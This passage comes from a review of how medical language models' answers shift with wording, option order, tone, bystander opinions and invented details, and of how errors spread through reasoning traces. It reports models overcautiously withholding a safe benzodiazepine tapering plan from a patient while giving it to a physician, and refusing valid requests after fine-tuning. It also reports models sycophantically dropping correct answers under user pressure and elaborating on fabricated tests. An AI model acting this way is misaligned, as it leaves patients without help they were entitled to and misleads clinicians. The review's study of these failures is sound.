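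The second finding has not held up in newer models. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found that medical training did not consistently help or hurt. Between 7% and 17% of the checked rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

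Rephrasing the question itself and replacing medical terms with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Expanding abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice had less effect. The models' confidence, again read from the option letters, changed by only 4 to 9 percentage points on average, so a doctor would get little warning from it that different wording might change the answer.

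How a hospital installs a model can also affect how stable its answers are. Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in a compressed form that needs less memory. On one set of questions, 7% of rewordings changed the compressed Llama 3.1-8B's answer, compared with 3% for the uncompressed version. Most other models showed smaller differences, and a few were slightly more stable when compressed.

### MedGemma and the order of the options

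The most dramatic figures come from a March 2026 study of MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, gave the version with 4 billion adjustable values 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, then changed the order of the options:

| Change to the options | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| All options move one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
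| All options move two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Wrong options trade places | 47.6% | 36.1% |

The average flip rate was 59.1%. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model often chooses an option by its position rather than its content.

Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on these numbers. The model answered 1,000 MedMCQA questions in four different orders, and its accuracy averaged 45.1%, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. These results would be very unlikely if a new order usually cut accuracy to between 20% and 27%.

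A marking error could produce the low scores. Suppose the marking program still counted the old letter as correct after the options moved. A model unaffected by the order would still choose the right option 47.6% of the time, but when every option had moved one place, the program would mark all those answers wrong. It would give credit only when the model chose the wrong option now under the old letter, which would happen on about a third of the other 52.4% of questions, or about 17% of all questions. When only the wrong options moved, the apparent score would stay at 47.6%, as it does in the table.

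This explanation is a guess, and a model that kept choosing the same option letter would produce much the same pattern. But the experiment with four orders fits a model that mostly chooses by content. Its answers agreed across orders 70% of the time on average, which is still a serious problem. The test behind the 59.1% figure needs to be rerun before anyone uses it to estimate how often MedGemma changes its answer.

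### MedGemma and the rest of the prompt

Sadanandan and Behzadan also varied the text around the question. Accuracy was 47.6% when the prompt asked only for a letter and 41.9% when it asked the model to think step by step. Adding three worked examples lowered accuracy to 35.7%, and combining worked examples with step-by-step reasoning gave 40.8%.

With worked examples in the prompt, the model chose A for 76% of the questions, although A was right for only 32%. Applying the position bias formula to the published shares gives 0.07 for the plain prompt and 0.22 with worked examples. The paper reports 0.14 and 0.47, but 0.47 is higher than the formula allows for this answer key. Position bias roughly tripled by either set of figures.

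Step-by-step reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 238 questions. This loss is harder to interpret because the researchers capped every reply at 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), which is short for discussing four options, and marked any reply without a readable answer as wrong.

Unreadable replies alone explain little of the loss, because they made up only 2.1% of the step-by-step replies and 1.4% of the plain ones. A bigger problem is that the marking program took the first valid letter it found. If a reply discusses option A first and runs out of space before concluding, the program may record A as the answer. This seems to have happened with a question about a white patch in a baby's mouth. The model began "A) Tuberculosis" and ran out of space while discussing the second option, and the program recorded its answer as A.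 The paper prints the options for two other step-by-step failures, and the recorded answer was also A in both.

Some of the loss therefore probably comes from cut-off replies. The published figures do not show how much, but a rerun with a higher limit would. The result is weak evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning helps medical models in general.

The last set of tests used PubMedQA and varied how much of the abstract the model saw. MedGemma 4B answered 45.8% of questions correctly with the full abstract and 34.5% with none. It scored 44.5% with one half of the abstract but only 13.8% with the other. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the 13.8% score to cutting the start of the text and advise developers to shorten passages from the end.

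But the paper's own methods section and results table describe the successful version as the one that kept the final half of the abstract, and the table describes the failed version as the first half. Other results support this reading. Accuracy was 41.9% when the model was given only the concluding sentences and 28.9% when it was given only the introduction. If the table is correct, the model needed the end of the abstract, where the findings are. A developer who followed the advice would therefore remove the most useful part.

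The 13.8% may not be a failure of reasoning. About 11% of the correct answers in PubMedQA are "maybe", so a model that always answered "maybe" would score about 11%. "Maybe" would be a sensible answer from a reader who had seen a study's methods but not its results.

### The same wrong answer under every phrasing

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReMedQA* that a right answer means little unless the model gives it consistently. But consistency doesn't show that an answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer across repeated runs of one prompt or across different phrasings.

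In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Clinical Question Answering*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five small open models on 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Each question appeared in five forms: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, one that told the model to answer as a practising physician, and one with almost no instructions. All 15,000 runs used a temperature of zero.

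Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on MedQA, at 0.89, but only 40% of its majority answers were right. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.78, and more accurate, at 49%. Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer under every phrasing on 77 of the 200 questions. Hariprasad also reports that it was fully consistent on 63.5% of them, which is 127 questions. The rest of the comparison follows from these figures:

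| Gemma 2's answers across five phrasings | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 50 | 39% |
| Not all the same | 73 | 30 | 41% |

Consistency therefore did not indicate whether Gemma 2 was right, so a doctor who rephrased a question to check an answer and got the same one again would have learned nothing about whether it was correct.

Gemma 2 is a weak model with about 2 billion parameters, and consistency is probably more informative in stronger models. In several of the studies of confidence, agreement between repeated runs separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But rewording a question can only expose an error if the model's answer depends on the wording. A changed answer is more useful evidence than an unchanged one, because when a question has only one right option, at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

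Showing a model evidence against its answer works somewhat better than rewording the question. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this on 746 MedQA questions that Qwen3-8B had answered the same way every time. Documents containing counter-evidence overturned 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents overturned none.

Hariprasad also concludes that telling a model to act as a physician lowers its accuracy. Phi-3 Mini scored 26.5% on MedQA with this prompt and 48.0% with the most basic one. However, replies were limited to ten tokens, and a model told to act as a physician may well use those up before giving an answer letter. About 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 MedQA replies contained no valid answer. If most of those came from the physician prompt, they could account for the whole drop. The physician prompt also didn't lower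 accuracy in every case, since Llama 3.2 had its best PubMedQA score, 65.0%, with it.

### How much current models change

Reordering the answer options has a small effect on most recent models. *SurgiQ* (2026) shuffled the options of a large set of surgical questions for 35 models, and most scores changed little. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), shuffling the options of 100 MedQA questions had no detectable effect on three of four models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 94% to 98%, a difference of four questions that may be due to chance.

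*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 76.5% to 32.0% on 200 MedQA questions after a shuffle, and by 27 and 45 points on two other sets. GPT-4o-mini is an older, smaller model, but these falls are so much larger than the others reported that the marking needs an independent check.

Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, twice with shuffled options, and found that the order of the options could still affect some frontier models, though it affected smaller models more. Grok 4's score varied widely on mARC-QA, the set of 100 deliberately strange questions. The score varied less when the researchers reran the test without changing the order, so sampling alone did not explain the effect.

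A model's score can stay similar even when some of its individual answers change. The clearest count of such changes is from outside medicine. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on more than 1,000 questions from the US law school admission test. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, while small models changed 25% to 30%. The small models' changes corrected answers about as often as they introduced errors, which suggests unstable guessing rather than a preference for certain positions.

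Wording also seems to matter little when the case is common and complete. In Xia's test from November 2026, the accuracy of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon varied by less than 3 points across six ways of telling the same patient's story. The models correctly diagnosed nearly all of the 400 cases, which covered 35 common conditions, so there was little room to detect an effect of wording.

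Harder questions about images produce more flips. The *PSF-Med* paper tested nine models on reworded questions about chest X-rays and found flip rates between 3% and 37%. In August 2026, saillab, the research group behind the test, published results for newer models on the 500 hardest questions from each of three X-ray collections. Kimi K3 gave different answers to the original question and its rewording in 5.7% of pairs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.4% with its thinking mode off and 9.5% with it on, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 9.7%.

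The group chose these questions because they were hard, so the rates do not estimate how often the models flip on ordinary X-rays. Some of the flips are also unrelated to wording. In the raw results from saillab (2026), GPT-5-mini changed 7.5% of its answers when the group reran identical questions from the US collection, compared with 11.2% after a rewording. Wording may therefore account for only about a third of the changes. The group did not do this check for the other models.

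A low flip rate on images can also mean that a model barely uses the image. On one set of questions in the *PSF-Med* paper, MedGemma 27B flipped about half as often as MedGemma 4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time, and the smaller one 66%. GPT-5-mini looks stable on the hard Vietnamese X-rays for a similar reason. It answered yes to only 4% of those questions, although yes was the right answer to all of them.

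### Option scoring, voting and fixed templates

For multiple-choice questions, one remedy is to skip the written reply and take the option letter with the highest token probability. This raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy on MedMCQA from 47.6% to 51.8% and reduced its position bias to 0.013.

At a temperature of zero, the written reply should match the most probable letter whenever the reply starts with a letter. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from replies that began with other text and that the marking program scored incorrectly. MedGemma 27B scored 64.5% with option scoring, which Sadanandan and Behzadan compare with its 38.2% on PubMedQA. Those are different tests, so the gain for the larger model is unknown.

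Option scoring does not eliminate sensitivity to wording. Alkaeed and colleagues used it throughout, and up to 17% of rewordings still changed the answer. Option scoring also requires token probabilities, which many closed models' providers do not release.

Voting over several orderings works with any model. The tester asks the question several times with the options in different orders, matches each letter to its option, and takes the most common choice. Suppose the CT scan of the aorta is option B in the first order, D in the second, A in the third and C in the fourth, and the model answers B, D, A and B. The scan wins with three of the four votes. The last vote goes to a different option and may reflect a bias toward position B.

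Voting across four orders raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy on 1,000 questions to 49.0%, from an average of 45.1% for a single order, but took four times the computing. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that a model could abstain when the orders disagree, but they do not report how accurate the answers were at each level of agreement. Gemma 2's results are a reason to measure this before using disagreement to decide when a model should abstain.

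Doctors and patients rarely give a model a list of options, so neither method helps with most real questions, but a fixed template can. In the *PSF-Med* experiments, software rewrote every question to MedGemma 4B as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" The flip rate fell from 15.6% to 12.4%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.6%. If the template had made every version identical, the flips should have almost disappeared at a temperature of zero. Presumably the name of the finding still varied, or the software did not fully convert every question.

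Changing the model's internal activity reduced flips further. The researchers found a pattern of activity in MedGemma 4B that was strong for formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and weak for casual ones ("Does this show a big heart?"). When the pattern was strong, the model was more likely to answer "no". Switching it off lowered the flip rate to 10.8%. Combining this with the template lowered the rate to 9.2%, but reduced accuracy by about 2 points.

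Further training can do more, but the retrained model needs testing on X-rays from other hospitals. Retraining a few of MedGemma 4B's layers cut its flip rate on the Spanish collection from 13.1% to 7.5% and raised its accuracy from 59% to 82%. Retraining all the layers gave the lowest flip rate of any model on the US collection, 3.3%, but accuracy on the Spanish X-rays fell to 40%.

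## Answers that change with who is asking and how the case is told

Patients do not write like exam questions. The man with chest pain might type "chest realy hurts, goes thru to my back", add that he is probably overreacting, and mention that his brother thinks it is indigestion. Some additions like these are evidence and some are not, so a tester has to decide beforehand which of them may change the answer:

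| What differs | Changing the answer is an error if | Changing the answer can be right if |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing, capitals | the meaning is still clear | a drug name or dose has become unclear |
| Tone | the symptoms are the same | distress is itself a symptom, as in a mental health crisis |
| Hesitant language | the patient is only being polite or anxious | the patient is unsure of a fact, such as how suddenly the pain began |
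| Extra details | they have no bearing on the diagnosis or the risk | they turn out to be relevant |
| Someone's opinion | the case is clear and the opinion adds no facts | the case is finely balanced, or the person has examined the patient |
| The asker's profession | a patient loses information needed to stay safe | the answer leaves out steps that only a doctor can carry out |

### Typing errors, tone and hesitation

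In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues made nine kinds of change to patients' messages from 61 artificial cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts, none about conditions in which the patient's sex matters. Simple software added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed the capitalisation. Llama 3 8B swapped or removed the patient's gender, and rewrote messages in a hesitant tone ("maybe", "sort of") or a "colourful" one ("wow", "really").

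Four models answered each message three times: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Llama 3 8B then read every reply and recorded whether it advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. The researchers also reran the original messages, so they could report only the changes beyond those that sampling produces. These are the results for advice to manage at home, averaged over the models, in percentage points:

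| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The effects of spacing and lower case are the clearest failures, because neither has any medical meaning. The effects of hesitant wording are harder to judge, because a patient who says they "maybe" have a fever gives weaker evidence than one who says they have a fever. Some of those changes in the answers may have been reasonable.

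Overall accuracy did not change, even though the models told more patients who needed care to stay at home. Other errors, presumably recommendations of unnecessary care, must therefore have become rarer. After the software added spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

Gourabathina and colleagues ran a second test on 1,333 exam-style cases, in which the models had to name the diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every change. The average fall was 7.5 points when the case was written as a paragraph and 7.6 when it was written as a dialogue, which does not support the paper's claim that the problem is worse in conversation. Changes as different as removing gender and adding spaces also lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, which is odd. A difference in how the researchers processed the original and altered cases could produce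 the same pattern, so this result needs repeating. However, every model tested on the NOHARM benchmark also did worse on clinically equivalent versions of its cases.

### Are people any steadier?

Doctors may also react to tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 US medical students and four models the same three questions about care, using 800 original and altered cases. It concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students.

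That conclusion depends on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. The measure is unsuitable here because the models almost never recommended managing at home. When a model gives the same answer nearly every time, there is little to predict, so mutual information is low even if no answer changes.

Suppose a model recommends home care in 2% of cases and never changes its answers, while students recommend it in 40% of cases and change 20% of their answers, equally in both directions. Mutual information is 0.14 bits for the model and 0.26 bits for the students, so the students look steadier than the perfectly consistent model.

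The students did less well when GPT-4 turned the cases into dialogues or summaries. They recommended home care over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original, while the models' advice barely changed. The summaries may have left out symptoms or made them seem milder, in which case the students were right to give different advice. No student saw two versions of the same case, so disagreement between students also counted as a change. The experiment therefore does not show whether practising doctors are more consistent than models.

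### Irrelevant and invented details

An irrelevant detail in a case can stop a safety measure from appearing. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The service displayed a banner with a crisis helpline in all 16 runs that described only the symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood results, which do not make a suicidal patient safer, the banner appeared in none of 16 runs.

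Other details are false, for example when a patient misremembers the name of a test or a clinician copies it wrongly. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted one invented detail in each case and counted a failure when a model elaborated on it. The 300 prompts included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a finding called the "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. A good reply would point out that the term is unfamiliar, ask about it, and deal with the rest of the case.

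The six models elaborated on the fabricated detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Changing the temperature made no significant difference, which suggests that the failures were not due to chance in sampling.

A high failure rate does not show how much harm would follow. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something invented, such as a bracket system or treatment protocol. About 90% of the 500 answers contained unsupported material, mostly references that the researchers could not verify. By the researchers' own definition, only 65 answers (13%) contained an error that could change treatment.

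The 13% average includes the 55 questions without an invented detail. By design, the serious errors came largely from the other 45 questions, which produced 225 answers. If all 65 serious errors came from those answers, the rate after a false premise was 29%. The questions were a stress test, and real patients and dentists would mention imaginary products far less often.

### A wrong opinion, before and after the answer

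An opinion differs from an invented test because it may deserve some weight. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, the model is right in 90% of such cases, and a colleague who judges independently is right in 80%. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

The model should lower its confidence but keep its answer. If it were right in only 60% of such cases, the same calculation would give 27%, and it should accept the colleague's diagnosis. How firmly the colleague speaks should matter only if firm colleagues are right more often.

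Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, found that the firmness of the wording mattered most. They gave eight models questions from MedQA and the harder Medbullets set, and added that other physicians had "ruled out" the right answer or thought it "might not be" right. The firmer wording caused more errors. The models also made more errors when the opinion was attributed to experienced physicians than to inexperienced ones. Telling the model that it was a medical expert, not an assistant, gave the commercial models some protection.

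GPT-4o was the most easily swayed by the wrong opinion. The three small open models changed little, and sometimes scored higher after being given it. These gains came from the prompt's wording rather than good judgement. The prompt named the right option while dismissing it, and some models tended to choose whichever option it named. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed this cue.

A conversation also allows the user to object after the model has answered. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, compared the two situations on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. In the first, the question itself came with a wrong suggestion. In the second, the model answered the plain question and then received a challenge, such as a senior clinician's belief that another option was right. A different kind of challenge gave no opinion, only a passage of 4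 to 10 sentences that supported a wrong option. GPT-4.1 wrote these passages under instructions to keep them medically accurate and not to contradict the right answer. Accuracy was as follows, with the last column showing the version that presented the passage as a search result:

| Model | Plain question | Wrong suggestion with the question | Wrong suggestion afterwards | Misleading passage afterwards |
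|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 89.3% | 48.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.1% | 89.5% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 89.6% | 87.0% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 24.4% |

Manczak and colleagues conclude that models withstand misleading material in the first message but not in later ones. The two columns for wrong suggestions support this strongly for Claude Sonnet 4, moderately for MedGemma 27B, and hardly at all for the others. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the suggestions before and after the answer were worded differently.

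The main results do not include a run in which the same passage came with the question in the first message, so the passage may have caused the large falls in the last column regardless of when it arrived. This is still a serious weakness for tools that use retrieval, because a search can easily return an accurate passage about the wrong disease, which does not change the patient's symptoms.

Claude Sonnet 4 also changed its answers without any new evidence. When the follow-up asked it only to check for unsupported assumptions, its accuracy fell to 69.6%, while no other model lost more than about 3 points. The researchers tested a version from May 2025 with its thinking mode off, so the figures may not apply to current Claude models.

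Models can also abandon a correct reading of an image under pressure from a user. According to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer on the EchoBench test in 46% of trials when a confident user asserted a wrong one, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians had the greatest effect.

### When a friend says it is nothing serious

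Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether other people's remarks about a patient's symptoms change how urgently ChatGPT Health tells the patient to seek care. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions between 9 and 11 January 2026, varying the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether the case included such a remark. The service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department at once.

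In the 30 cases where doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable, adding a comment raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. According to the paper's abstract, these comments were from friends or family playing the symptoms down, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. But the methods section shows that some comments raised a false alarm instead. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, and eight of the 40 occurred without any comment.

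Of the 32 changes that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. Comments had no significant effect in the 30 cases with a single right level. The experiment therefore shows that a bystander's opinion can change a close decision, but not that it regularly leads a model to send patients with clear emergencies home.

A remark from a relative or friend can contain evidence that should make the advice more urgent. For example, "My wife says I was confused this morning" describes a symptom the patient may not have noticed, whereas "My friend says it's nothing serious" describes no symptom.

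The study became better known for finding that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 runs of clear emergencies (52%). These runs covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 other runs covering stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, so it would probably have sent the man with chest pain to hospital.

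In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed how much triage failure rates depend on the form of the answer. In their own version of the asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. On the original study's emergency cases, free-text answers did worse. Across six models, 50% of them were not urgent enough, compared with 17% of answers to the original prompt. All the free-text failures recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours".

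They also ran two of the emergency cases in all 16 versions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 of the ketoacidosis case, and its recommendations varied most when the prompt included someone's comment. A comment may therefore affect what some models recommend even in clear emergencies, although the versions also differed in other ways.

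### What doctors learn and patients do not

A patient taking 6 mg a day of the sedative alprazolam had ten days of pills left. Her psychiatrist had retired, no other doctor would help, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all ten runs when she asked for a schedule to reduce the dose gradually, but it gave a detailed plan in all ten when the prompt presented the same facts as a psychiatrist's question.

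The case comes from Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, which tested six models on 60 scenarios where the medically correct answer conflicts with a model's usual caution. In 22 of them, the researcher wrote one version from a patient and one from a physician. An omission score from 0 to 4 measures how much necessary help is missing, with 4 meaning a complete refusal. Excluding GPT-5.2, the average was 1.38 for patients and 1.00 for physicians. Gringras distinguishes three causes of missing help:

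| Model | Omission score, patient | Omission score, physician | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.10 | 0.45 | Training to withhold |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.53 | 2.15 | Lack of ability |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.09 | 1.61 | A filter that removes finished answers |

Claude's answers to physicians show that it could produce the information. Llama 4 did badly whoever asked. GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern to Claude because a third of its answers to physicians were empty, but none of its answers to patients were. In a scenario about rationing insulin, nine of ten answers to the physician were empty. The paper attributes the empty answers to a filter that reacts to dense drug terminology.

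These causes are harder to separate than their labels suggest. Each scenario lists actions that a good answer should include, and the paper distinguishes sensitive actions, which are likely to trigger a model's caution, from uncontroversial ones. Llama 4 covered 35% of the sensitive actions for patients and 55% for physicians, a larger gap than Claude's (74% and 90%), so it also appears to withhold information from patients. Claude gave physicians more of the uncontroversial actions too (88%, compared with 76% for patients), which suggests that professionally worded questions generally draw fuller answers.

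The two versions differed in more than the asker's profession, because the patient described a personal problem and the physician asked for an evidence-based protocol. In a follow-up, a lawyer or a layperson who showed some knowledge also received the fuller answer, so a medical title was not necessary. Claude Opus 4.6 did the main scoring, which included scoring its own answers. A gap of 0.27 points remained when Gemini 3 Flash did the scoring and Claude's answers were left out. The scenarios cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Gringras kept only those that had caused problems for at least four models in a pilot.

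Patients and doctors should not get identical answers, because a psychiatrist, unlike a patient, can prescribe a substitute drug and monitor the person taking it. Six control scenarios covered requests where caution is correct, such as a request for an insulin dose without the information needed to calculate it. But the patient with ten days of pills still needs a plan she can follow, a warning not to stop suddenly, and a list of the signs that mean she should go to hospital.

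### Why models give way, and what helps

Part of the explanation is probably preference training, which favours the kind of answer people like. Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with the user in 90% of comparisons when the user is right, and in 60% when the user is wrong, because they sometimes miss the mistake. Agreement wins most comparisons in both cases, so training favours agreeing every time. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites a study by Sharma and colleagues that found it in five commercial assistants across four tasks and concluded that training was the likely cause.

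Gringras proposes a similar explanation for withholding. If training heavily penalises dangerous advice and barely penalises missing advice, refusing is the safest way to earn a reward. This remains a hypothesis, because ranking models by the intensity of their safety training did not predict the gap between their answers to patients and to physicians.

Sycophancy does not explain all of these changes in answers. It has no obvious connection to the effect of extra spaces in a prompt. Sycophancy should also make a model more responsive to a direct suggestion than to a passage that leaves the conclusion open, but GPT-4.1 lost 3 points after direct suggestions and 45 after the passage presented as a search result. Developers train models to use the text they receive, and that training may matter more here than sycophancy.

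A warning in the prompt can help considerably. Omar and colleagues report that, in the test with invented details, a one-line caution reduced the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5. The warning reduced that model's failure rate from 65% to 8%, according to a summary of the same title by a vendor, OwnYourAI. On these figures, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o with the warning but no better without it.

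In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested both prompts and training. They asked models to write false claims about drugs, for example that acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed them to refuse, GPT-4o refused 31. When it also told them to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 and gave the right reason. The instruction to recall facts works only if someone can anticipate which fact the user has got wrong.

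Further training on 300 examples of such requests removed that requirement. GPT-4o-mini then refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, up from 12, and Llama 3 8B refused 99, up from 30. Both models also became better at rejecting false claims about singers, writers and places, so they had learned more than a list of drug names.

The training also made both models refuse some reasonable requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 valid requests and Llama 3 8B with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals, but a doctor whose correct requests are refused a quarter of the time would probably disagree. In most of the experiments with wrong opinions, the user is always wrong, so a model that never changes its answer gets the best possible result, even though it would also ignore a doctor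 who had noticed a real mistake.

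## How errors enter and spread through a chain of reasoning

To treat a patient, a doctor has to work out what the findings mean, which disease explains them and what to do about it. When a language model writes out these steps, a false step can lead to the wrong treatment, or it can go unnoticed because the model still recommends the right treatment.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a farm worker collapses after spraying a field. His pupils are small, he is sweating, drooling and wheezing, and his heart rate is 48. A sound reasoning trace could have six steps:

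1. The patient has small pupils, a slow heart, heavy secretions and a wheeze.
2. Together, these signs suggest too much acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals from nerves to organs.
3. Organophosphates, which many pesticides contain, block the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down.
4. He fell ill after spraying, so organophosphate poisoning is the likely diagnosis.
5. Atropine blocks many of the effects of acetylcholine, so he needs atropine.
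6. The answer is atropine.

The trace can go wrong in several places:

| False step | What the trace contains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Misread finding | "The pupils are wide" | The model suspects a drug that blocks acetylcholine, which atropine would make worse |
| Invented fact | "A blood test shows low enzyme activity" | The answer is still right, but the reader believes that a test has confirmed it |
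| Wrong order of events | "The wheeze began before he sprayed the field" | The model diagnoses asthma and misses the poisoning |
| Conclusion that contradicts the trace | Atropine is the antidote, but the answer is neostigmine | The patient gets a drug that blocks the same enzyme as the poison |

The last error comes from a real test. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that MedGemma identified organophosphate poisoning, named atropine as the antidote and then chose neostigmine. Given the marking problems in that test, neostigmine may not have been the model's actual conclusion. But according to the review *Critique of impure reason*, clinicians who read DeepSeek-R1's traces found the same kind of mismatch.

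A trace can also fail because something is missing. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) define 14 kinds of error, including a missing safety check, a skipped prerequisite and a list of possible diagnoses that is too short. They planted such errors in sound traces to test whether models could find them. In one example, step 5 contains an invented result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release. The result carries through to steps 8 and 9, but the trace still ends with the correct diagnosis.

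When a question includes an image, models often make the most errors in the first step, describing the image. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models describe a medical image, recall the relevant knowledge and then combine the two. They measured each later step after giving the model reference versions of the earlier ones. On average across four question sets, Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 25.8% of image descriptions, 4.0% of knowledge steps and 2.3% of final inferences. The rates for MedGemma 4B were 51.1%, 33.4% and 30.5%.

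The error rates for image descriptions may be too high, because another model wrote the reference descriptions. Qwen3-VL-32B failed this stage on 50.8% of questions but answered 63.8% correctly, so on at least 14.6% of questions it gave the right answer despite a description marked as false. Either the errors in those descriptions did not affect the answers, or some of the descriptions were wrongly marked as false.

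### How small error rates add up

If each step has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that a trace of n steps contains no error is

pⁿ

If each step is independently right 97% of the time, about 83% of six-step traces (0.97⁶) would be free of error. With 20 steps, only 54% would be. For 95% of six-step traces to be free of error, each step would have to be right 99.1% of the time.

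Each step in a real trace builds on the text before it, so errors are not independent. If the farm worker's trace starts by wrongly listing wide pupils, a wrong diagnosis and a wrong treatment are likely to follow. Errors then cluster in fewer traces. At 97% accuracy per step, 100 six-step traces contain 18 false steps on average. If errors were independent, they would be spread over about 17 traces. If every trace were either entirely right or entirely wrong, all 18 would be in just three. The formula assumes independence, so it can overestimate how many traces contain errors and underestimate how many errors each flawed trace contains.

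Models can also correct themselves, for example by returning to the case and noticing that the pupils are small. If a model corrected half of its false steps, about 91% of six-step traces would end with no uncorrected errors. Even an uncorrected error does not always change the answer, as the AFP example shows.

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread in answers to open-ended questions about medical images. GPT-5-mini labeled every sentence of each reasoning trace valid or invalid. The final answer was wrong more often when the first invalid sentence came earlier. In the four models that the researchers later trained, 65% to 73% of the sentences after an early or mid-trace failure were also invalid.

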